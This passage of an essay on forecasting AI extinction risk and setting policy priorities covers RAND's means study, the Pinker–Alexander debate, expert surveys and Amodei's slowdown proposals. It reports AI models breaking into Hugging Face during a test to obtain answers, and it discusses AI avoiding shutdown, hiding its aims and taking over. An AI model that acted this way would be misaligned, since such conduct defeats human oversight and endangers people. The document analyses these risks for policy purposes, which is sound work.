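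Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the result, because each side could summarise the other's arguments well. Disagreement over whether capable AI will arrive does not seem to explain it either, at least as the study defined it. The sceptics gave a 90% probability, and the worried group 88%, that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically important fields by 2100. They disagreed about what would happen next. The worried group's median estimate for when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

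The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. They also doubted that AI systems would often develop goals that could lead to extinction, thought it would remain hard to kill everyone, and expected society to respond better. The worried group started from the extinction of large mammals on most continents when humans arrived. They were also more willing to trust multi-step theoretical arguments, whereas the sceptics wanted to see dangerous behaviour demonstrated.

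One of the best questions the participants found was whether METR, or a similar group, would report by 2030 that an AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The institute calculated that the answer would, on average, close about 1.2 points of a 22.7-point gap. That is less surprising than it sounds. If a single question could be expected to settle most of a disagreement, people who had thought about it would already disagree less. (The break-ins during security tests in 2026 are closer to the evidence that the sceptics wanted, but breaking into a server is easier than surviving attempts to switch you off.)

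The two groups' forecasts were much closer when the institute asked about the next thousand years. The worried group gave a 40% chance of severe harm from AI, and the sceptics gave 30%. But this question covered more outcomes as well as a longer period, so the closer forecasts don't show that the groups disagree only about when the danger would arrive. The added outcomes included a halving of the world's population and a fall in average wellbeing below 4 out of 10. Neither counts as an existential catastrophe, which in the study meant extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

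If the sceptics' 30% risk were spread evenly over a thousand years, the chance of such an outcome before 2100 would be roughly 2.7%. They gave a 0.12% chance of an existential catastrophe by then, which is about 23 times lower. So either they expect most of the danger well after 2100, or they think the additional outcomes included in the 30% are much more likely than extinction or permanent collapse, and probably both. One commenter on the study, who otherwise mostly sided with the worried group, thought extinction was perhaps a fifth as likely as extremely bad outcomes in general.

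### Whether an AI could get the means

Carlsmith and the tournament's forecasters mostly had to guess whether an AI could physically kill everyone. In 2025 RAND, a research organisation known for its work on nuclear strategy, studied that question alone. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* He and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They then tried to disprove it by examining three dangers that people already worry about.

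RAND researchers found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. People are so numerous and widely scattered that even using every nuclear weapon in the world would probably leave some alive. The researchers could not rule out extinction by disease, though they also could not establish that it was likely, according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025). A pathogen that killed 99.99% of humanity would still leave more than 800,000 people, and RAND's Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species, so an AI would also have to reach communities that had cut themselves off.

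The third danger was deliberate heating of the atmosphere with gases that trap much more heat than carbon dioxide. RAND judged that this could make the Earth uninhabitable, which might disprove its hypothesis, but it was unclear how much AI would contribute.

None of the three scenarios could happen by accident. The AI would have to aim at extinction, gain control of important physical systems, persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and keep running after the people who maintain it had died. Vermeer thinks somebody could plausibly build an AI with all four abilities, perhaps without meaning to.

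The last requirement matters most for timing. AI currently depends on people to run power stations, make chips and repair equipment. "AI 2027" accounts for this dependence. In its scenario, superintelligence exists by early 2028, but the AI kills humanity only in mid-2030, after covering much of the land with its own factories and solar panels. Robots would have to improve enormously to meet that schedule.

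RAND's study has several limits, some deliberate. It covers three known dangers and leaves out any weapon an AI might invent. It considers the dangers mostly one at a time, though the team acknowledges that an attacker could combine them. RAND examined whether an AI could succeed, but gave no date and no probability that one would try. A collapse that permanently reduced humanity to a few million people would count as an existential catastrophe, but RAND set out to study only complete extinction.

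The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* makes a different objection, which is that once people have permanently lost control, an AI could take as long as it liked to kill isolated survivors. This is a good reply to the argument that the last survivors would be hard to reach. It also means that the last chance to prevent extinction could come long before extinction itself. If humanity lost control in 2035 and died out in 2200, the deadline for preventing extinction would have been 2035, and a forecast of extinction by 2100 would have missed the danger.

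### Reasons to think it is not close

*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that AI will change the world over decades, as electricity did. It distinguishes between inventing a method, turning it into useful products, and getting people and organisations to adopt them. The last step is slow. Factory owners, for example, gained little from electric motors until they redesigned their buildings and working methods around them. Hospitals, banks and power companies will be even more cautious, because their mistakes can do serious harm and regulators oversee them. On this view, people will have time to notice failures and correct them before AI controls much that matters.

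This is a strong argument against extinction soon, because the machinery an AI would need to survive without people has to be built and adopted first. It is a weaker argument against people losing control of AI soon. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test, which didn't require anyone to adopt them. AI companies also hand work to AI much faster than hospitals do.

Other sceptics doubt that current methods will produce capable AI. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, has long argued that language models lack an understanding of the physical world and will not reach human-level intelligence. In July 2025 Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* reported that many AI researchers doubted whether models trained to predict the next word would lead to AGI. It also said that language models were no longer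 improving as rapidly as they had in 2022 and 2023. Progress since then has made that claim look badly wrong. Some ability may still be beyond current methods, but it has become harder to say which one.

The best-known recent sceptic is Steven Pinker, a Harvard psychologist who dismissed AI extinction scenarios in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*. On 20 September 2026, Scott Alexander challenged him to a public debate. Pinker declined, calling such debates a spectator sport, and set out his case in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026). He still called most of the scenarios "preposterous", starting with the "paperclip maximiser", an imaginary AI that turns everything, including people, into paperclips.

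Pinker first argues that intelligence is not a single quantity that one can extrapolate from animals to people to an all-knowing machine. He says any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only by observing it and doing experiments. This matters for timing because an AI studying how a new disease spreads, or how a new kind of robot behaves, might have to wait for the results just as people do.

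Pinker also thinks the scenarios confuse intelligence with a wish to dominate, according to IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家*, a Chinese summary of the letter. Evolution gave people that wish, and engineers need not build it into a machine. But he admits that he underestimated language models and did not foresee how recklessly companies would release them, and he takes bioterrorism, cyberattacks and poorly controlled AI agents seriously. He recommends careful engineering with independent oversight, clear accountability and human control.

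### Reasons to think it could happen within ten years

Alexander replied in his own open letter that he needed no theory of intelligence. GPT-6 is better than GPT-3 at practically everything, and he expects GPT-9 to be better again. He reminded Pinker of similar doubts from 2019, 2022 and 2023, and the models improved after each. Progress will level off at some point, but he saw no reason for that to happen just below the human level. He also cited research in which a single factor explained about 80% of the variation in AI models' scores on very different tests, from grammar to software engineering. So it is reasonable to call an AI "more intelligent", just as it is reasonable to call a cruise ship bigger than a person even though things can be big in different ways.

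Alexander has the stronger argument in this part of the exchange, because the trend is clear and Pinker's own admission supports him. But the trend is evidence mainly for the first of the four steps. It makes it likely that AI will eventually surpass people at most things, without showing how fast AI could act in the physical world or what goals it would have.

The usual reply to Pinker on aims is that an AI could be dangerous without seeking power for its own sake. Participants in the tournament pointed out that a system pursuing almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, since that would stop it from achieving the goal, and that it might use up resources people need. The Hugging Face break-in is a mild example. As far as anyone can tell, the models were trying to get answers to test questions, not to gain power. Killing billions of people is still a very large step from there,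 and the incident doesn't show how likely that is.

Society's response could also be worse if AI arrives early. Less worried tournament participants expected regulators to act, people to refuse AI control over critical systems, and AI to help with safety research. More worried participants expected companies to hand over control because it was efficient. The defences that the less worried group expected take time to prepare, and a sudden arrival would not allow that time. Someone who expects capable AI in 2028 may therefore reasonably use a higher r than someone who expects it in 2060.

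Hubinger's 10% is less extreme than it sounds, given the arrival forecasts. If there is an 80% chance that capable AI arrives early enough to do its damage by 2036, a one-in-eight chance of disaster after it arrives is enough to give 10%. Replacing one in eight with the superforecasters' 1% gives 0.8%. If two people agree that AI is coming soon, their remaining disagreement is about its aims, the means available to it and how well people respond.

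Alexander's estimate of the chance of extinction has varied between one in five and one in three, but *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026) notes that he has attached no date to it. He also forecasts a 50% chance of AGI by 2034. If his 20% estimate applied equally to every arrival year, and disaster came soon after AGI arrived or not at all, the chance of extinction by the mid-2030s would be about 10%. That is close to Hubinger's 10%, although Alexander's undated estimate is at least twice as high.

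Several of the most eminent people in the field give similar numbers for "P(doom)", slang for the probability that AI ends in disaster. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) reports that Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, told the BBC in September that 10% was "not unreasonable", but also that nobody really knows how to produce a sensible estimate. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) reports that Bengio gave a 20% probability in 2023 that AI "turns out catastrophic". It also cites a survey from the same year, in which 38% of respondents who had published at leading AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task.

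Only Hubinger's number is clearly about the next ten years. Bengio's has no date, and the survey's respondents answered on the assumption that the AI had already arrived. Both support the view that r is far from negligible, but a reader has to combine them with a forecast of when the AI will arrive to get a near-term risk.

It is also unclear how far expertise in building AI helps in predicting whether it will kill people. Prospect criticizes journalists for assuming that the builders must know best, and quotes the linguist Emily Bender on how the coverage decided who counted as an expert. People at AI companies see unreleased models before anybody else. That gives them an advantage on the first step and some advantage on the second, but not obviously in predicting epidemics or how governments will behave.

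### Whether anyone can estimate this at all

Pinker calls these estimates "moods with decimal points", according to Robbins (2026) in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*. Narayanan and Kapoor make the same complaint in more detail in *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, an older essay that they republished in October 2026. They say a forecaster has three ways to persuade a sceptic. The first is to count similar past events, as car insurers do, but nothing similar to extinction by AI has ever happened. The second is to calculate from a reliable theory, as astronomers partly can for asteroids, but no such theory exists for AI. That leaves the third, personal judgement, which is a guess that looks like a measurement when it is given as a number.

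The essay objects to governments restricting what people can do, for example by limiting the release of open AI models, based on a number that nobody can justify to the people the restrictions hurt. It accepts that companies may find forecasts like these useful, and it does not object to forecasting in general. Narayanan himself advises another of the Forecasting Research Institute's projects, a panel of AI experts.

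Published estimates vary widely. In 2023, a group of nine forecasters gave a 30.5% chance that AI would kill most of humanity by 2200, while the tournament's figures were far lower. The philosopher Carissa Véliz, who compared the two in an interview with The Irish Times, concludes that predictions are "all over the place because we are clueless". Different dates and definitions explain some of the spread, but the tournament's estimates for 2100 differed eightfold even with both held constant.

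However, a government that refuses to give a number must still decide what to do about AI. Doing nothing treats the probability as low, while imposing strict limits treats it as high. Splitting the guess into four steps makes it easier to inspect, because some steps rest on better evidence than others. Arrival forecasts can use measured trends, and RAND could examine physical means by ordinary calculation. Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism applies most strongly to the other two steps, the AI's aims and society's response. A policymaker could reasonably ignore the difference between 5% and 10% and still ask which of the four steps someone thinks will fail, and why.

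Forecasters can also build a track record on smaller disasters. Harford describes a project called the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, in which AI systems forecast losses caused by AI, from a billion pounds or a thousand lives up to a tenth of the world's population. They give AI less than a 0.5% chance of killing about a billion people by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050. We will know fairly soon whether they predict the smaller losses well. That would be useful, but a forecaster who is excellent at predicting fraud and industrial accidents could still know nothing about extinction, which might happen in a completely different way.

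Most of the questions from the 2023 collaboration will also have answers by 2030, so readers will be able to tell which side better understood this decade's AI. The Forecasting Research Institute leaves open how much a better record on those questions should increase trust in that side's views about 2100.

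## Present and future AI harms: what to act on first

AI already helps people commit fraud and spread false information, whereas the chance that it will kill everyone is a matter of judgement. Legislators, researchers and charities have to decide how to divide their limited time and money between these dangers. They often describe this as a choice between "near-term" and "long-term" risks.

### What "near-term" and "long-term" mix together

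Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, found that AI researchers use these two labels for four different things:

- Capabilities: whether the harm comes from AI that exists now or from much more advanced AI.
- Impacts: whether the effects fall soon or far in the future.
- Certainty: how well people understand the harm and how sure they are of it.
- Extremity: how large the harm could be.

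All four are matters of degree, and a harm can be near in one respect and far in another. Suppose a bank's current software wrongly refuses mortgages to people from poor districts. This harm is near in capability because the software already exists. It is far in impact because, although the first refusals happen immediately, families who cannot buy a house have less to leave to their children, so the effect on inequality could still be growing in fifty years.

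A long-term risk can also become a near-term one. In 2020 an AI takeover was a standard example of a long-term issue, because it would require much more advanced AI. But if AI matches the best human researchers in 2027, as Lifland and colleagues now expect, a takeover could be only a few years away.

| Harm | AI needed | When the effects fall | Certainty | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud with cloned voices | Present | Now | High | Mostly individual victims |
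| Biased mortgage software | Present | Now and for decades | Medium | Large groups |
| AI takeover by 2030 | Much more advanced | Within four years | Low | Everyone |

Mixing up the four leads people to argue without addressing each other's claims. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni answered Nick Bostrom's warning about superintelligence with a survey in which experts did not expect it soon. Two other researchers replied that Bostrom's argument never assumed superintelligence was close. Prunkl and Whittlestone think Etzioni and Bostrom really disagreed about how important the problem was and whether anyone could usefully work on it yet.

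Some disagreements are about values, so no forecast will settle them. Someone who believes society should help the worst-off first may choose to work on biased software even if they accept that AI could be extremely dangerous by 2030.

### The charge of distraction

Many people who work on present harms think that talk of extinction draws attention away from those harms. In a 2023 editorial, *Nature* told people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* quotes the editorial and disputes it.

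Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), writing for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, make the case at more length in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*. They take long-term risks seriously but object to how some people weigh them. Multiplying even a 1% chance of extinction by an almost unlimited number of future people gives a result that outweighs any harm to people alive now, including violations of their rights. They also think such calculations give more weight to dangers with short, simple causes. Rights violations could weaken democracy until countries can no longer cooperate against a serious threat, but that route to collapse is harder to model and gets less attention.

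Loi and colleagues add that a focus on distant catastrophe suits AI companies because it does not threaten their current business. This argument was more convincing in 2025 than it is now, because fear of catastrophe has led to bills that would let the government block a company's models.

Their evidence of influence is fairly specific. The charitable funder Open Philanthropy directed $336 million to AI safety research, and in 2022 its fellowship programme placed an adviser with Senator Martin Heinrich, who became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy. This shows that people worried about extinction have money and access, but not that the money would otherwise have gone to work on bias or labour conditions. The same donors might have spent it on preventing pandemics.

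In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether such narratives distract the public. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 in Britain and the rest in the United States. Some participants read five headlines about AI as an existential threat, others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read none. Participants then rated various harms.

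The existential headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The table shows how the same headlines changed ratings of immediate harms, compared with the control group.

| Rating of immediate harms | First measured | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's ability to cause them (1–5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Likelihood within ten years (1–10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
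| Impact if they happen (1–10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

After correction for the many tests, only the first figure, +0.18, is clearly different from zero. The fall of 0.42, which the distraction claim predicts, narrowly missed significance and did not recur in the third and largest experiment. In every group, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people care less about present harms. It is much weaker evidence about legislators and funders, because participants can rate every danger highly, but a Senate committee that spends a week on superintelligence cannot spend the same week on biased software. The experiments also could not test the effect of reading such headlines for years. The results support little beyond Hoes's statement in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic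 Future Scenarios* that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" reduce alertness to present ones.

Warnings of extinction may also be too weak to displace other concerns. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that such warnings have not produced lasting public action, and that people worry more when they hear about jobs, relationships and mental health.

In Congress, concerns about present and future AI harms have sometimes led to the same bills. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that legislators from both parties proposed AI bills after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. One of them, on tracking and controlling AI agents, would address a harm that had already happened and help against more dangerous agents later. However, nobody knows what its sponsors would have worked on otherwise.

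### What 272 experts feared by 2030

A funder who wants to compare present and future harms needs estimates of both on the same scale. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) tried to produce such estimates in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, using a Delphi study. In this method, experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The team recruited 272 experts from 37 countries and ran three rounds between September and November 2025. For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm that might occur over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic.

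On average, they gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe if governments and companies took no new precautions. They also estimated the chance if everyone took practical, cost-effective precautions. These are the five risks they considered most severe.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe by 2030, no new precautions | With precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
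| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | 5–10% |

Environmental harm and unemployment also stayed above 10% with precautions. The panel thought these and false information, which many people would call "present" harms, could also become catastrophic within five years.

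These percentages look more alarming than they are, because the threshold for catastrophe is fairly low. Catastrophes include more than a million deaths, financial losses above $100 billion, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. A loss of $100 billion is roughly a thousandth of one year's world output. Equating this with a million deaths values each life at $100,000, so the financial threshold is much easier to reach. AI experts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gave a 0.35% chance of catastrophe by 2030, but there a catastrophe meant the death of a tenth of humanity, so both sets of estimates could be right.

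The estimates also look high when taken together. If 18 risks each had an independent 10% chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. Saeri and colleagues warn against this calculation because the risks overlap and the panel never estimated the combined chance. Even so, anyone who takes the individual estimates literally has to believe that the risks overlap a great deal.

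The panel may also tend to overestimate the risks. Its members were specialists in AI risk, and some volunteered through a public form. They rated only risks within their own expertise, so each estimate comes from 34 to 163 people who had chosen to work on that problem. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that such experts may be more worried than others and less accurate than practised forecasters.

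The study's biggest gap for anyone setting priorities is that it does not cover which precautions would work or what they would cost. A 12% risk that nobody can reduce may deserve less money than a 7% risk with a cheap remedy.

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report by an international group led from Beijing and Cambridge, sorts harms by the response they need. Crime, false information and failures of critical systems are already causing harm and can spread quickly, so they need a fast response. Effects on jobs and education build up slowly, which leaves time to monitor them and adjust. For harms that may be impossible to reverse, the group wants safeguards and limits in place before companies deploy the AI. Sorting harms this way is more useful than asking whether they are near or far, because a government can pursue all three responses at once.

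### Acting before the evidence or after the options have narrowed

Setting limits in advance means acting on incomplete evidence. In 1980 the British scholar David Collingridge described the dilemma now named after him. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, businesses and customers depend on it and change is expensive.

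Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, describes the same dilemma for AI. Premature rules could be badly designed and obstruct progress, but a mature understanding of the risks could take decades to develop. Karnofsky suggests releasing a rough version of the safety rules early and revising it often, as developers do with software. AI companies already do this with "if-then commitments", which are promises to add a particular safeguard if a model shows a particular ability.

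That approach works well for mistakes people can recover from. A company that sets its limit for hacking ability too high can lower it after a break-in, but it may not be able to correct a limit for AI that could take over. An if-then commitment also needs a precise trigger. RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* suggests that governments should rethink their plans if AI substantially automates more than 50% of AI research. Whether that has already happened at Anthropic depends on what "substantially" means, since Claude led only about a quarter of the company's research in August but did large parts of nearly all of it.

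### Whether to plan on short timelines

Some people argue that anyone unsure when advanced AI will arrive should plan as if it will be soon. Few people are preparing for an early arrival, so extra effort may achieve more, and the risk of a takeover is probably higher if society has had little time to get ready. In many cases, preparing too early is also safer than preparing too late. RAND's researchers note that planning for inconvenient scenarios often produces tools that help in easier ones.

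The main argument against this is that some valuable work takes many years. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) gives as examples reaching students, supporting politicians early in their careers and building up AI safety research in China. Someone certain that AI would automate its own research by the end of 2027 would skip all of these. Patience also lets resources grow. Forethought says that the effective altruism community, which funds much of this work, has grown by 10% to 25% a year. Another eight years at that pace would make it about two to six times as large.

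People who plan for an early catastrophe may also be relying on a weak argument. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, criticises "AI 2027" and Yudkowsky and Soares's book for depending on three linked claims: AI will rapidly improve itself, this will produce superintelligence, and the result will be lethal. Someone who doubts this argument can still support measures that would be useful even if only the first claim is true, such as better security at AI companies.

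Forethought compared how much good the same effort would do if AI fully automated AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. For work to prevent a takeover, the benefit is

reduction in the chance of takeover × value of the future without a takeover.

Forethought estimates that the future would be worth 30–50% more if automation came in 2035 than if it came in 2027, mainly because slower change makes it harder for a few people to seize power. The future would be worth less if automation came in 2045 than in 2035, because Forethought expects China and other authoritarian countries to have more influence by then. Lowering the chance of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 case would therefore do as much good as lowering it by 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 case.

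Forethought thinks that researchers and policymakers who already know the field should probably concentrate on the possibility that AI research is automated soon. Donors may do more good by preparing for automation around 2035, since new organisations need time before they can spend large sums well. Work to improve a future without an AI takeover, for example by preventing coups, probably matters most if AI research is automated ten or more years from now.

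The estimates come from a rough research note, and the comparison depends partly on a political judgement about China that many people would dispute. Forethought also deliberately left out how likely each date is. If a donor could lower the risk by one point in either case, and the future is worth 40% more in the 2035 case, then 2035 is the better target when the two dates are equally likely, but 2027 is better, by 2 to 1.4, when it is twice as likely as 2035. The November 2026 forecasts have therefore strengthened the case for early dates since Forethought wrote. But Ord's advice to spread probability over many years still supports dividing the work among several dates, particularly for a large funder.

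### The chance that a safeguard comes too late

A forecast of when AI will arrive also gives the probability that a safeguard will be ready too late. Suppose a government starts work now on a safeguard that takes two years, so it will be ready at the end of 2028. Its chance of being too late is the forecast chance that the AI arrives before then.

Scott Alexander's forecast from June gives AGI a 25% chance by the end of 2027 and 50% by the end of 2034. The chance that it has not arrived therefore falls from 75% to 50% over seven years. If the hazard rate is constant during that time, it is ln(0.75 ÷ 0.5) ÷ 7, or 5.8% a year. The chance of arrival by the end of 2028 is then

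1 − 0.75 × exp(−0.058) = 29%.

The table compares this with two other forecasts, filling in the missing years of Ord's in the same way.

| Time the safeguard needs | Ord, March 2026 | Alexander, June 2026 | AI Futures Project, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | Under 10% | 25% | 35–65% |
| 2 years | Just under 10% | 29% | At least 35–65% |
| 5 years | 24% | 41% | At least 35–65% |

The columns are not strictly comparable, because the forecasters are dating somewhat different kinds of AI and only the AI Futures Project had seen METR's report on Anthropic. Still, even the most relaxed forecast gives a five-year safeguard about a one in four chance of being late. On Alexander's forecast, finishing it in two years would lower that chance by 12 percentage points. (This is Mosca's inequality with a forecast in place of a fixed date.)

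A safeguard finished after the AI arrives can still be useful. But if it has to be ready beforehand, people can improve the odds of that only by finishing it sooner or delaying the AI.

### Amodei's proposals to slow down

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants to act on both present and future harms. In September 2026 he warned that within six to 12 months, AI agents with harmful aims could take over large numbers of computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying that "even an extra year or two" of safety research could greatly reduce the risk.

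On 30 November he proposed five principles for a law covering the most advanced developers, which Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* summarises:

- Companies would have to assess the risks before they train a new model or use it internally, as well as before release.
- Independent testers would examine models, and the government could block unsafe ones.
- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with access similar to an employee's.
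- Companies would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to develop the next one.
- Companies could not go beyond certain levels of capability until their safety measures met a matching standard.

The waiting period would have the most effect when AI is improving fastest. If a company takes 12 months to develop each model, a 90-day wait adds at most a quarter to the development time. If AI has cut development to one month, the same wait reduces the pace from 12 new models a year to three. Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. In practice the slowdown would be smaller, because researchers could continue working with the older model during the wait. Even if they couldn't, it would take between four and 12 waits to add up to the "year or two" he wants.

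Anthropic has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Suppose there is a 50% chance that dangerous AI arrives during 2027, spread evenly over the year. Delaying every developer by six weeks would push about six percentage points of that chance into 2028. A delay at one company does much less if its competitors carry on. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that Amodei calls Anthropic's measures experiments, not permanent commitments, and that he gives no values for the capability limits in his proposed law. Those limits would probably be the most important part of the law and the hardest to agree on.

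Critics disagree about whether the plan is too weak or too strong. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports much of it but doubts that risk reports and audits would stop a company that wanted to get around them. Representative Greg Casar wants to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control. Amodei rejects even a pause, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits of AI are large, and he believes companies can build it safely. As thezvi points out, the concern about authoritarian states would not apply to a pause that included every country, and Amodei gives little evidence that companies can build AI safely.

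Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, who fears that the regulator would have too much power and that the leading companies would write the rules to keep others out. Exempting smaller companies reduces the second danger, but the first is real because officials who can block a dangerous model can also block a safe one for political reasons.

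### Waiting until a risk is "imminent"

An earlier draft bill from Anthropic would have given the government much less power. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the October draft let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, "imminent" risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. The Commerce Department would have had to ask a federal judge, and no other agency could have suspended a model. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that this might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today.

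The FRONTIER Act, which members of both parties introduced in July, would have let the commerce secretary restrict a company's AI development if its actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". A court could read "imminent" as judges do in American waste law, which allows the harm to come later. If it instead read the word as "about to happen", the government might have to let a company keep training a model that officials expected to become dangerous in two years, even if there would be no good time to stop it later.

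Newer bills are stronger. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three, including a revised FRONTIER Act, that would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and allow limits on how fast capabilities grow. It covers much of what Amodei asked for, and Le Pogam's objection to a powerful regulator applies to it at least as strongly. Casar would still consider any law that only slows development too weak.

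Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it passed. If Congress passed it in mid-2027, they would begin at the end of 2028, like the two-year safeguard in the table. That would be more than a year after the period when, Amodei warned, AI agents could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Congress could shorten the delay by starting with the parts that need the least preparation, such as incident reporting, and postponing capability limits until the new regulator has the staff to set them.
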